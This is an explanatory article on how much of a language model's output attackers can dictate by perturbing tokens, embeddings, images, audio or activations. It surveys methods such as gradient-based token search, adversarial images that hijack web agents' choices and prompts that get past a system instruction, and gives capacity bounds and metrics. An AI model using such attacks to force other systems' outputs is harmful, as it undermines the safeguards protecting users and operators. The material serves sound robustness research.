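# How Much Output Control Adversaries Gain from Token, Embedding, Image, Audio and Activation Inputs

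## What does an attacker control when they control an input?

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model alters an input so that the model produces an output the attacker chose, or at least a wrong one. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, where small changes to a photograph's pixels can turn one label into another. Language models output free text, so an attacker can target whole sentences instead of one label out of a thousand. Many of these models now also accept images and sound, which gives attackers more kinds of input to alter. How much of the output an attacker can dictate depends on which input they control and how finely they can adjust it.

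In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Stanislav Fort (2025) gave a small language model the prompt "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Fort left the words unchanged and altered only the 1,024 numbers the model uses to represent the first word, "A". Altering 25 of them made the model answer "turtle". When Fort could alter all 1,024, the model completed the sum with 40 tokens (pieces of text, often words or parts of words) from a war poem Fort had chosen.

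### From text to the next token

Nobody could have typed that change into a chat window, because the model first cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with its index number. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in the models that Fort used and 262,000 in a recent family of open models (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The model then looks up the embedding for each index, which is a vector of real numbers, and combines it with information about the token's position. Ma, Gao and colleagues describe this sequence in *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026). The 1,024 numbers behind "A" are one such embedding.

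The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position with information from earlier positions. The vectors inside the model are called activations, and the embeddings are the activations that enter the first layer. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It appends one likely token to the text and runs again. The model produced the poem this way, one token at a time. Because later positions draw on earlier ones, the altered numbers at the start could influence every step.

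Fort splits the model's computation into f_before, which turns the text S into vectors, and f_after, which does everything else. A normal user can vary only S in f_after(f_before(S)). Fort's attacker adds a perturbation P to these vectors, giving f_after(f_before(S) + P), and can therefore reach vectors that correspond to no text.

### How images and sound enter

In the typical vision-language model that *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, a vision encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, and a projector maps those vectors into the space of the text embeddings. The language model then processes them alongside the text embeddings. An image vector does not have to match the embedding of any word.

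*Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In this model, an image of 448 by 448 pixels holds 602,112 color values. The encoder splits it into 1,024 patches, and the projector merges these into 256 vectors of 3,584 numbers each, or 917,504 numbers. Although the vectors contain more numbers than the image, an attacker who controls only the pixels can produce only the vectors that some image maps to, and so has less control than one who sets the vectors directly. Other models compress the image more. Gemma 3 splits an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages the patch vectors in groups of sixteen to get 256 vectors, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), so differences that cancel out within a group never reach the language model.

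Models process sound in much the same way. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that resamples a recording to 16,000 samples a second, converts it into a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands, and passes that through an encoder that emits 25 vectors a second. A small network then fits these vectors to the width of the text embeddings. The model also receives the sound as discrete audio tokens. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 works without an encoder. It projects raw 48 by 48 pixel patches and raw audio chunks of 640 samples straight into the embedding space, so the attacker's data goes through very little computation before it reaches the language model.

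### Discrete tokens, continuous channels and gradients

Text tokens are discrete. No token lies halfway between "turtle" and "friend", and the token with the next index number may be unrelated to either. An attacker can change embeddings, pixels and audio samples in very small steps. Image files are also discrete, since they store whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the steps are small enough that an attacker can treat the values as continuous and round them at the end. The attack images in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) were rounded this way before evaluation.

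Gradients are useful to an attacker who can change the input in small steps. The attacker first defines a loss, a number that shrinks as the target text becomes more probable. The gradient is the list of derivatives of that loss with respect to every input number. Each derivative gives the direction to nudge its number and how much a small nudge will help. One backward pass through the model computes all the derivatives, whether there are a thousand or half a million. The attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Fort's standard attacks took 300 such steps.

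With tokens, the gradient can only suggest which substitutions might help, because a small step from one token's embedding almost never lands on another's. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains that Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known token attack, uses the gradient to shortlist substitutions and then has to run the model on the candidates to find out which one helps. Optimizing a free vector first and then converting it into text doesn't easily avoid this problem. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports an optimized embedding that disrupted a reasoning model but lost its effect when it was replaced with the closest real tokens, because the gap between the vector and those tokens was larger than the attack could tolerate.

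Attackers who use images usually try to keep the picture looking normal to a person. To do this, they limit how much any single value can change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. Under a budget of 8/255, each red, green or blue value may move by at most 8 of the 255 steps. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, point out that 4/255 is 1.6% of the intensity range, and that at 1/255 a value can only stay where it is or move up or down by one. Larger budgets give attackers more control, but the gains shrink as the budget grows. For an attack on web-browsing agents, *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) reports an average success rate of 73.2% at 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255.

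Fort's attack had no such limit. One of the 25 numbers in the "turtle" example moved by more than 8 units. People don't look at embeddings, so there is little reason to keep the change small, but attackers in embedding and image experiments are therefore rarely equally constrained.

### Exact strings, meanings, decisions and disruption

"Control" can mean several different things. The strictest is making the model output an exact string, as with the poem. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits, so 40 tokens take about 625 bits, or somewhat fewer in practice because parts of any English poem are predictable. Images can also force exact strings. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) optimized each of five arbitrary photographs to make the model repeat the user's own text between randomly drawn dictionary words, with an average success rate of 90%.

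An attacker may care more about the meaning of the output than its exact wording, for example wanting the model to describe a cat when the photograph shows a dog. Zhang and colleagues count such an attack as successful only if the model names the false object, confirms that it is present and denies that the real one is. Their attack, which pulls the image's internal vectors toward those of a cat picture, met this standard in 38.2% of cases at a budget of 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. A second attack, optimized for one exact answer to one question, did well on that question but met the standard in only around 24% of cases across the same range of budgets. An attack can therefore force a particular answer without changing what the model reports about the image when asked a different question.

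A single decision can require far less. Picking one of sixteen buttons takes 4 bits, fewer than a single token carries. The web-agent attack targets this kind of decision. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* does too, steering which option a computer-using agent selects with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

The easiest goal is disruption, where any wrong output will do. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) compared disruption with control of meaning on four open models at ε = 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255. Disruption succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, while making the model describe a particular other image succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time, depending on the model.

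*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) found an even wider gap at 16/255. Of 6,615 answers, 66.4% changed measurably, but only 50 contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and 2 contained it verbatim or nearly so. BLIP-2 lowered the overall rate of change because it gave a third of the answers and none of them changed, while nearly every answer from the other models did. The attack also used a separate network to convert its target phrase into noise for ordinary photographs, which Liu and Lao acknowledge partly erases the phrase. A more direct attack would presumably have delivered it more often. The same experiment could be reported as 66% or 0.03% successful, depending on what counts as success, so it helps to check how a published rate defines it.

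### What the attacker knows about the model

Control over an input is separate from knowledge of the model behind it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attack as one made with minimal knowledge, often with only the ability to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For language models, white-box access in practice means access to the weights, which an attacker needs to compute gradients. Fort's experiments assume this access. NIST notes that the main reason to study such a strong attacker is to test systems against the worst case.

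The most important gray-box case for images is access to the vision encoder alone. The encoder makes up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the models of Zini and colleagues. Developers also reuse encoders. Gemma 3 and its relative T5Gemma 2 share one with about 417 million parameters, so an attacker who has it has part of several systems. Such an attacker has no gradient from the output text. They can push the image's vectors toward those of another image or away from the original, but they cannot optimize directly for a sentence. Their natural goals are therefore to disrupt the output or to impose a chosen meaning. *PA-Attack* (2026) compares encoder-only attacks with a budget of 2/255 to a black-box attack that uses 16/255, which suggests how much larger a perturbation an attacker may need without access to the encoder.

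An attacker with only query access does not have the target model's gradients. Some interfaces return the model's scores, which the attacker can use to estimate which changes help, while others return only the final answer. *TROPT* (2026) catalogues token attacks, some of which need gradients, others the full set of output scores, and a few only the ability to submit tokens. An attacker can instead build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target.

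### How large is each channel?

One way to compare the channels is to count the bits an attacker could in principle set. The embedding below comes from *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026), a model that takes text, images and sound and stores 4,096 numbers per position at 16 bits each. A common audio recording format uses 16 bits per sample.

| Unit of input | Values the attacker sets | Bits per value | Nominal size in bits |
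|---|---|---|---|
| One token, vocabulary of 50,304 | 1 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| One token, vocabulary of 151,748 | 1 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| One embedding of 4,096 numbers | 4,096 | 16 | 65,536 |
| Color image, 224 × 224, any change | 150,528 | 8 | 1,204,224 |
| The same image, budget of 8/255 | 150,528 | 4.1 | about 615,000 |
| The same image, budget of 1/255 | 150,528 | 1.6 | about 239,000 |
| One second of audio at 16 kHz | 16,000 | 16 | 256,000 |

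The budget rows come from counting the settings still available to the attacker. Under 8/255, a pixel value has 17 options (eight steps down, eight up, or no change), which is 4.1 bits. The budget therefore removes only about half of the nominal channel, and even at 1/255 the image nominally carries more bits than three embeddings. An embedding nominally carries about 3,800 times as many bits as a token from the same model.

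These figures are upper limits, and actual control can be far lower. Fort suspects that models do not use all 16 bits in each number, and his measured attack resistance, the number of input bits needed to control one output bit, is well above one. Encoders also discard information. At 25 vectors a second, each vector represents 640 audio samples, or 10,240 bits, less than a sixth of what a free embedding of 4,096 numbers could nominally hold.

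In an extreme case, Arokiaraj and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B output the three tokens of "A coconut." by altering a 448 by 448 image within a budget of 16/255. That budget nominally gave them about 3 million bits, while the target takes about 52. The model did not choose the second target token for any of the 200 images, even with the first already in place, although the word "coconut" appeared in the model's own descriptions of 38 images. The result needs some caution because it covers only one model and one phrase. The second token also ranked exactly 3,488th in the vocabulary for every image, attacked or not. Arokiaraj and colleagues interpret this as a fixed property of the model, but it could also mean that their measurement did not reflect the image at that step.

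## How is control per degree of freedom measured?

### The counting bound

A channel's size in bits puts a hard limit on how freely an attacker can choose the output. Suppose a model always picks the token with the highest score, a rule known as greedy decoding. The same input then always gives the same output. An attacker who controls B bits can submit 2^B different inputs, so they can get at most 2^B different outputs. A text of t tokens from a vocabulary of size V has V^t possible versions. An attacker who wants to be able to force any one of them needs 2^B to be at least V^t, which gives

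t ≤ B / log₂ V.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) applies this bound to an embedding of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each. The embedding holds 32,768 bits, so it can determine at most about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256.

The bound applies only to text that the attacker chooses freely. An attacker who controls a single bit might switch a model between two long poems it has memorized, but could not get a third. A long output is therefore weak evidence of control unless the same method works for many other targets of that length.

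Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, adapt the count to vectors whose numbers the model cannot fully use. If d_eff of the numbers in each vector have an effect, and the model can distinguish q values of each, then m vectors have a capacity of m × d_eff × log₂ q bits, compared with n log₂ V bits for n tokens from a vocabulary of size V. Even with only two distinguishable values per number, a vector with 17 useful numbers has more possible combinations than a vocabulary of 128,256 has tokens. The formula assumes that every combination is usable.

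Real models fall short of the bound partly because many inputs produce the same output. Kuratov and colleagues optimized different random starting vectors to reproduce the same 64-token text. The successful vectors lay far apart, and every straight line they tested between two of them passed through vectors that caused errors. Each duplicate uses an input that could have produced a different text. The duplicates don't hinder an attacker, who needs only one working vector.

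### Attack multiplier and attack resistance

Fort measures control with a simple linear rule:

t_max = κa.

Here a is the number of input positions whose embeddings the attacker controls, and t_max is the longest target the attacker can force while meeting a set standard of success. The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens the attacker gains per position.

To estimate κ, Fort draws random tokens for both the context and the target, optimizes a perturbation, and records the fraction of target tokens the model predicts correctly. The test uses teacher forcing, which means the model sees the correct earlier tokens for each prediction, even if it would have written something else. Fort repeats the test for targets of one to more than 1,000 tokens, fits an S-shaped curve to the results, and takes t_max as the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Plotting t_max against several values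 of a gives a line with slope κ.

Two extensions allow finer tests. If the attacker can alter only a fraction f of the numbers in each embedding, the rule becomes t_max = κfa. If one perturbation must also make n different contexts continue with n different targets, the attacker has to fix n times as many tokens, so

t_max = κfa/n.

For example, an attacker might control half the numbers in eight embeddings and have to hit eight targets at once. This attacker has half an embedding per target, so t_max should be the same as for an attacker who controls half of one embedding and has one target. Fort tested twelve combinations on one model, including this one, and all followed the line.

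A model with wider embeddings gives the attacker more numbers per position, so κ alone is a poor way to compare models. Attack resistance corrects for this:

χ = dp / (κ log₂ V).

An embedding has d numbers of p bits each, so the attacker controls dp bits at one position. Specifying the κ output tokens controlled by that position takes κ log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. The ratio of the first quantity to the second, χ, is the number of input bits used per output bit. A value of 1 would match the counting bound, while Fort's embedding attacks gave values between 15 and 49. For attacks that replace tokens, the input and output use the same vocabulary, so log₂ V cancels and χ is 1/κ.

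The most literal measure of control per degree of freedom is d/κ, the number of input values needed per output token. In Fort's models this number nearly equals χ, but only because each input value has 16 bits and each output token carries 15.6 bits.

### What a vector adds to the model's own predictions

A language model can predict part of an ordinary text without help, so that part should not count as the attacker's control. Kuratov and colleagues, who place one optimized vector in front of a text, use three measures that handle the predictable part differently.

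Decoding capacity is the length of the longest text for which the share of tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector exceeds a threshold, 99% in the experiments. This length includes tokens the model would have predicted without the vector. Token gain is the number of tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector minus the number it predicts correctly without it.

Information gain counts bits instead of tokens:

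C_H = H_without − H_with.

H is the text's total cross-entropy, the sum of −log₂ of the probability the model gives each correct token. If the vector raises a token's probability from 1/1,024 to 1/2, that token's contribution to H falls from 10 bits to 1, a gain of 9 bits. A token that the model already ranked first adds nothing to token gain, but it can add a little information gain if the vector raises its probability. Kuratov and colleagues warn against directly comparing information gain between models with different vocabularies.

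Another measure, capacity utilization, is token gain divided by the counting bound. It is essentially the reciprocal of attack resistance (χ), with token gain in place of κ, so a utilization of 20% corresponds to a χ of 5.

### How often control succeeds

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, fix the length of the input and measure how often an attacker can reach the target. An output y is reachable from a fixed text x₀ if some added prompt makes the model produce y. Prompts that simply write out the answer themselves do not count. Rᵏ(x₀) is the set of outputs reachable with at most k prompt tokens. For a dataset of pairs of x₀ and y, a model is k-ε controllable if

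Pr[y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀)] ≤ ε.

If prompts of up to ten tokens reach 97% of the targets, then k is 10 and ε is 0.03. These values can't be converted into κ or χ because the target length stays fixed, at one token in Bhargava and colleagues' tests. With a vocabulary of 65,536, the size they give for the Falcon models, ten prompt tokens carry 160 bits and the target takes 16. The prompt therefore has far more bits than the counting bound requires, so any failures come from the model or the search. The value of ε also depends heavily on which targets are in the dataset, since some are much harder to reach than others.

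### One result counted in two ways

The choice of measure can change the estimated control per degree of freedom by a factor of three. Kuratov and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 792 tokens of random words from one vector. The vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. The vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so a freely chosen token takes 16.97 bits, and the vector can specify at most about 3,862 of them (the counting bound).

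| What counts as output | Output bits | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|
| Longest text, 792 tokens at 16.97 bits | 13,439 | 4.9 |
| Average token gain, 623 tokens at 16.97 bits | 10,575 | 6.2 |
| Average information gain | 4,541 | 14.4 |

A small part of the difference comes from comparing a maximum with an average, and the step from 4.9 to 6.2 removes it. The rest arises because the tokens were not freely chosen. Kuratov and colleagues drew random words from a list of 100,000, so each word carries at most 16.6 bits. If the model splits a word into two tokens, counting log₂ V for each gives 33.9 bits. But the model can often predict the second half of a word from the first, without the vector's help. The measured gain is about 7.3 bits per token gained.

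Fort drew each target token uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so log₂ V is the right number of bits to count per target token in that experiment. Comparing a χ of 5 for Llama with Fort's values would suggest that Llama is several times easier to control, but most of that gap would come from counting the bits differently. The figure of 14 allows a fairer comparison, although the two experiments also used different standards of success.

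### What the measurements depend on

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) adds target tokens one at a time and stops when it can no longer get every token right within a fixed number of steps. Together with the earlier experiments, its results give six different values for the number of tokens one vector can control in Pythia-1.4B, whose embeddings have 2,048 numbers. Fort used the v0 release of the model.

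| Experiment | Target | Tokens that must be correct | Maximum steps | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Random tokens | 50% | 300 | 128 |
| Kuratov and colleagues | Random words | 99% | 5,000 | 139 |
| Kuratov and colleagues | Books | 99% | 5,000 | 160 |
| Tarasov and colleagues, learning rate 0.01 | Books | 100% | 10,000 | 188 |
| Tarasov and colleagues, learning rate 1.0 | Books | 100% | 10,000 | 558 |
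| Tarasov and colleagues, modified loss | Books | 100% | 50,000 | 768 |

The largest differences come from the optimization. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, tripled the token count with the same model and type of text. The choice of texts also adds noise. At a learning rate of 0.5, Tarasov and colleagues report an average of 544 tokens in one experiment and 430 in another, and some of their experiments used 10 texts instead of 50.

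The last row of the table also shows that token count and information gain can move in opposite directions. Tarasov and colleagues divided the model's scores by 0.25 before computing the loss. This exaggerates the differences between scores, so the optimizer gains less from further raising the score of a token that already leads narrowly. With the usual 10,000 steps, the count rose from 421 to 670 tokens while information gain fell from 1,622 to 1,346 bits. The vector made more tokens the model's top prediction, but with less certainty. With five times as many steps, the count reached 768 tokens and the gain reached 1,498 bits.

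How much that certainty matters depends on how the model generates text. Under greedy decoding, each target token only needs to be slightly more probable than any other token. If a system instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will produce a 100-token text in which every token has a 90% chance only about once in 38,000 tries.

At Fort's t_max, the model gets only about half of the target tokens right, but κ counts all of them as controlled. Counting only the correct ones would roughly halve κ and double χ. Fort describes the 50% success threshold as arbitrary.

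An attack can score highly under teacher forcing and still produce almost none of the text the attacker wanted. If every token is correct under teacher forcing, greedy generation reproduces the text, because the model's own output matches the tokens the test would have supplied. But one early error can make everything generated after it wrong. Tarasov and colleagues found that vectors for Llama-3.2-1B scored 99.0% under teacher forcing but only 0.2% when the model generated freely. The errors were concentrated in the first two tokens.

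Token counts overstate control when the target text is predictable. For Llama-3.1-8B, decoding capacity was 1,568 tokens for books and 792 for random words, while information gain was similar at 4,866 and 4,541 bits. Some text is far more predictable than a book. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) reports that tokens in QwQ-32B's reasoning carried about 1.0 to 1.3 bits each on average, against a maximum of 17.2 for the vocabulary. Counting each token of such a target as 17.2 bits would overstate the attacker's control by a factor of 13 or more. Information gain can also vary with the type of text. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 793 bits for books and 1,108 for random words.

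χ depends on how many bits each input number is assumed to have. Storing the same numbers at 32 bits instead of 16 would double χ without making the model harder to attack. If Llama-3.1-8B effectively used only 4 of the 16 bits, its χ would fall from 14.4 to 3.6. Fort did not measure this effective precision, so the published values of χ depend on the storage format as well as the model.

### Why measured capacities are lower bounds

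A successful search proves that a suitable input exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists, because the optimizer may have missed it. Bhargava and colleagues note that their own experiments give only a lower bound on the size of the reachable set. For a fixed standard of success, better search can therefore raise κ, decoding capacity and information gain, and lower χ and ε.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Kuratov and colleagues found an average information gain of 4,866 bits on books. Tarasov and colleagues raised this to 5,605 bits by adding a loss term that keeps the model's activations close to their normal values. The nominal limit is 65,536 bits, so the true capacity could lie anywhere in a wide range.

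Lowering the upper end of that range requires a proof. Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of the model that moves information between positions. The fixed text contributes to the layer's output, and if too much of that contribution points away from the desired output, no choice of k controlled vectors of limited size can correct it. The amount they can correct grows in proportion to k. The theorem does not extend to a full model, where many such layers act in sequence.

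## How much output can text tokens dictate?

When an attacker controls whole tokens, the counting bound limits κ to at most 1 for freely chosen text, because an input token carries no more bits than an output token. The first measurement of κ for tokens was far below this limit, but it used a weak search on a very small model.

### Replacing tokens in a small model

Fort ran the token experiment on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Each trial started with a context of 40 random tokens and a random target of one, two or four tokens. The attacker could replace the first *a* tokens of the context. The search went through these positions one at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each one and keeping the token that made the target most probable. Fort then fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the embedding experiments to find the number of attack tokens at which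 50% of attacks succeeded.

| Target tokens | Attack tokens needed | Attack tokens per target token (χ) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 33.4 | 8.4 | 0.120 |

Fort combines these into a κ of about 0.12 and a χ of about 8.3, so an attacker needs roughly eight input tokens for each output token. Altering embeddings in the same model gave a κ of 24. The token average of 0.12 gives the least precise estimates the most weight. The usual weighting, which favors the most precise estimates, gives about 0.10, or a χ of about 10. Three target lengths are also a small sample for testing whether control grows in proportion to the number of attack tokens. The experiment had little room for longer targets, since forcing four tokens already meant replacing 33 of the 40 in the context.

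The search is a bigger problem because, with 12 attack tokens, it tests only about 600,000 of more than 10^56 possible prompts. It also fixes the first token before testing options for the second, so it can miss tokens that work only in combination. The true κ for Pythia-70M could therefore be anywhere between 0.12 and 1.

### Which next tokens can a short prompt force?

In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues tested three larger models, Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. They placed prompts of up to ten tokens before Wikipedia excerpts and tried to force a single next token. For prompts of four or more tokens, they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which can revise earlier token choices.

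Success depended heavily on the target. In a test with 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts, the prompts forced the token that actually came next over 97% of the time on every model. This is the easiest case, because a model often ranks that token highly anyway. For the 75 tokens that each model considered most likely, the success rate was at least 85%. For targets drawn evenly from the full likelihood ranking, it was 46.4% on Falcon-7B. For Falcon-7B at k = 10, ε was 0.03, 0.11 and 0.54 for these three sets of targets.

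Among the targets that the search could reach, tokens with a low original rank needed prompts about as long as those with a high one. Four or fewer prompt tokens were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A token's low probability in normal use is therefore weak evidence that an attacker cannot force it.

The result for targets drawn uniformly at random is close to Fort's. Ten tokens could force Falcon-7B to output 46% of single-token targets, while Fort needed 11.7 tokens to force half of them on a model a hundredth of the size. The comparison is loose because Wikipedia text, unlike a random context, pulls the model toward a sensible continuation.

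### Better search and longer targets

*Claudini* (2026) suggests how much control earlier searches missed. AI agents rewrote existing attack algorithms and tested them on the harder task of forcing a model to output ten random tokens, using 15 freely chosen input tokens and no other text. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest of 33 existing methods reached an average loss of 4.02 on new targets. Automatic tuning lowered this to 2.45, and the best algorithms from two of the agents reached 0.26 and 0.24.

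*Claudini* reports losses for this task rather than the share of tokens that were correct, but the loss implies a minimum for that share. The losses appear to be per-token averages in natural-log units, since failed methods scored about 12, the loss from guessing uniformly over Qwen's vocabulary. A target token with a probability of one half or less has a loss of at least 0.69. With an average loss of 0.26, at most 38% of the tokens can fall in that range, so at least 62% must be the model's top choice under teacher forcing. By Fort's 50% standard, 15 input tokens controlled ten output tokens, so κ is at least 0.67 and χ is at most 1.5.

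The larger model and the lack of other context may explain part of the gap to Fort's 0.12. But search clearly explains a lot of it, because the loss fell from 4.02 to 0.26 on the same model and task.

One of the agents, running GPT-5.5, put the target itself into the starting input, which was long enough to hold it, and reached a loss of 0.04. The researchers excluded this as a shortcut, which makes sense for comparing search algorithms, but an attacker would have no reason to avoid it. Asking a model to repeat a text takes a roughly fixed number of extra tokens, so κ approaches 1 for long targets, and the attacker needs neither gradients nor weights. Optimized tokens are mainly useful when the model would refuse such a request, when a filter would recognize the target in the input, or when the attacker has fewer tokens than the target contains.

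### When a prompt can be shorter than its output

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, studied the last of these cases. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ACR = |y| / |x*|,

where |y| is the length of the target in tokens and |x*| is the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly under greedy decoding. They count a training text as memorized if the ratio is above 1.

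Tests of 100 random sequences of 3 to 17 tokens on Pythia models of several sizes never found a prompt shorter than the target. The counting bound predicts this. For a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 50,000 times as many sequences of t tokens as shorter prompts, so at most about one random target in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself, regardless of the model or search method.

Memorized text is different because the prompt only has to identify it, and the model's weights supply the words. For example, Llama-2-7B-chat produced a particular 16-word quotation when given a request for a famous quote plus two optimized tokens. Two tokens carry about 30 bits, enough to pick one item from a list of a billion. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added a system instruction not to give famous quotes, their search still found a prompt of nearly the same length.

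For almost half of a set of famous quotes, a prompt shorter than the quote could make Pythia-1.4B output it. The same was true of some Wikipedia sentences, typically ones that appear many times on the internet. The share of quotes that a shorter prompt could produce grew with model size between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

A short prompt can also produce a long output without memorization. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention that a chat model asked to count from 1 to 1,000 will do so, which gives a very high ratio of output length to prompt length. Attackers can get long outputs this way but have little choice over what they say, because few texts can be described so briefly.

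New but ordinary text falls in between. The search found no shorter prompt for any sentence from Associated Press articles published after the models' training, although the bound does not rule one out. If a model needs four bits per token to predict a 20-token sentence, the sentence contains about 80 bits, and six prompt tokens can carry 94 bits, so the search may have missed shorter prompts. A different search method produced the same pattern, but it was slightly weaker. Because better search methods achieved so much in *Claudini*, the finding for news text is less secure than the one for random text.

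### Controlling attributes and probabilities

Attackers sometimes need to control only a property of the text, such as its formality, rather than its exact words. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured how well ordinary requests control such properties. They used fixed prompt templates, scored formality from 0 to 1, and told the model after each attempt whether its text was too formal or too informal. With a plain request, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters could reach the whole scale within five turns. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not.

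Larger models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random values. Setting formality to within 0.1 takes little more than two bits, and any written request carries far more than that, so the limit here is how the model interprets the request. This limit also varies by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing strings of a requested length between 1 and 10. Cheng and colleagues point out that their guarantees apply only to the prompts they sampled, so an attacker who searches more widely could do better.

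In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) tried to control the probabilities of all possible next tokens on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The easiest distributions to produce had very low entropy (one token takes nearly all the probability) or very high entropy (the probability is spread evenly). Distributions with moderate entropy were harder, especially when no small group of tokens stood out. Untrained networks showed the same pattern, so training is not the cause. Prompts made of real tokens matched the targets less closely than freely optimized vectors did. Forcing one particular token is a low-entropy target, so an attacker who wants a fixed answer has an easier task than one who wants a model to choose among many answers with set probabilities.

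### Why finding a prompt can be hard

Bhargava and colleagues proved their limit only for a single self-attention layer. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves results for whole transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A hard prompt is made of real tokens.

In their first theorem, Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt can bring a given transformer's loss below a chosen value on a set of queries with desired answers. The prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. The result holds even for a single query and under greedy decoding. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case.

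The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a transformer. Solving the puzzle means finding an assignment of true and false to a list of variables that satisfies every clause in a formula, or showing that none exists. The vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each clause. A variable is true if its token appears often enough in the prompt and false if the token is left out. The attention layer measures each token's share of the input, and later computations check the clauses. The model outputs the desired sequence of clause tokens with high probability only if the prompt encodes a solution, so a fast method for finding prompts would also solve these puzzles quickly.

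This worst-case result depends on building a new transformer for each puzzle, so it does not show that prompts are hard to find for a typical target on a trained or deployed model. If a model repeats text on request, finding a prompt that produces the target is trivial. Yu and colleagues also say that the hardness result for optimization applies to finding the best possible prompt, while practical searches stop at a locally good one.

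### Short prompts and long prompts

Other theorems in the same paper show that if the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, its effect on the average loss per token shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. The prompt may still strongly affect the beginning of the answer. The counting bound also means that some long answers have no short prompt that produces them.

The theorem is consistent with the two-token prompt for a famous quote because the loss measures each token given the correct earlier tokens. Once a memorized text has begun, the model predicts the rest without help, so the prompt only has to affect the start. The theorem rules out a short prompt that keeps correcting a model throughout a long text it would otherwise get wrong. It doesn't establish how long an answer must be before the effect appears in any real model.

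At the other extreme, if a long enough prompt makes the model give a certain answer to one query, it does so almost equally well for every other query of the same length that ends in the same token. The theorem assumes that the answer is longer than the query and that the prompt is longer than c × (answer length)^d, where c and d > 1 depend on the model. With such a prompt, if N of these queries need different answers, the average loss cannot fall much below ln N, the loss from picking one of the N answers at random.

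An attacker may want this, since one prompt then forces the same output whatever the user asks. However, the prompt has to grow faster than the answer, and κ falls toward zero. The theorem gives only a length at which the effect is certain, so a much shorter prompt may be enough on a particular model.

Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's length can avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues prove this only for specially constructed transformers. They also ran a small test with 90 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows how many each model answered correctly on the first attempt.

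| Text added to the problem | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A general instruction to reason step by step | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A hint for that problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| The hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The general instruction changed none of the totals, although it tended to delay the first error. The test does not separate the effects of length and content, because each hint contained the core idea of the solution in about a tenth of the answer's length. The combined prompt was also far from fully determining the answer. With all 90 hints, the models sometimes followed the wrong one, but they still solved many more problems than with no hints.

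## How much more do embeddings and activations give an attacker than tokens?

An attacker who can set one embedding freely gets far more control than one who can choose one token. Fort measured both on the smallest Pythia model and found that the embedding gave about 200 times as much control. The embedding figure comes from attacks on eight models, which Fort also used to test whether control grows in proportion to the number of values the attacker sets.

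### Attacks on eight models

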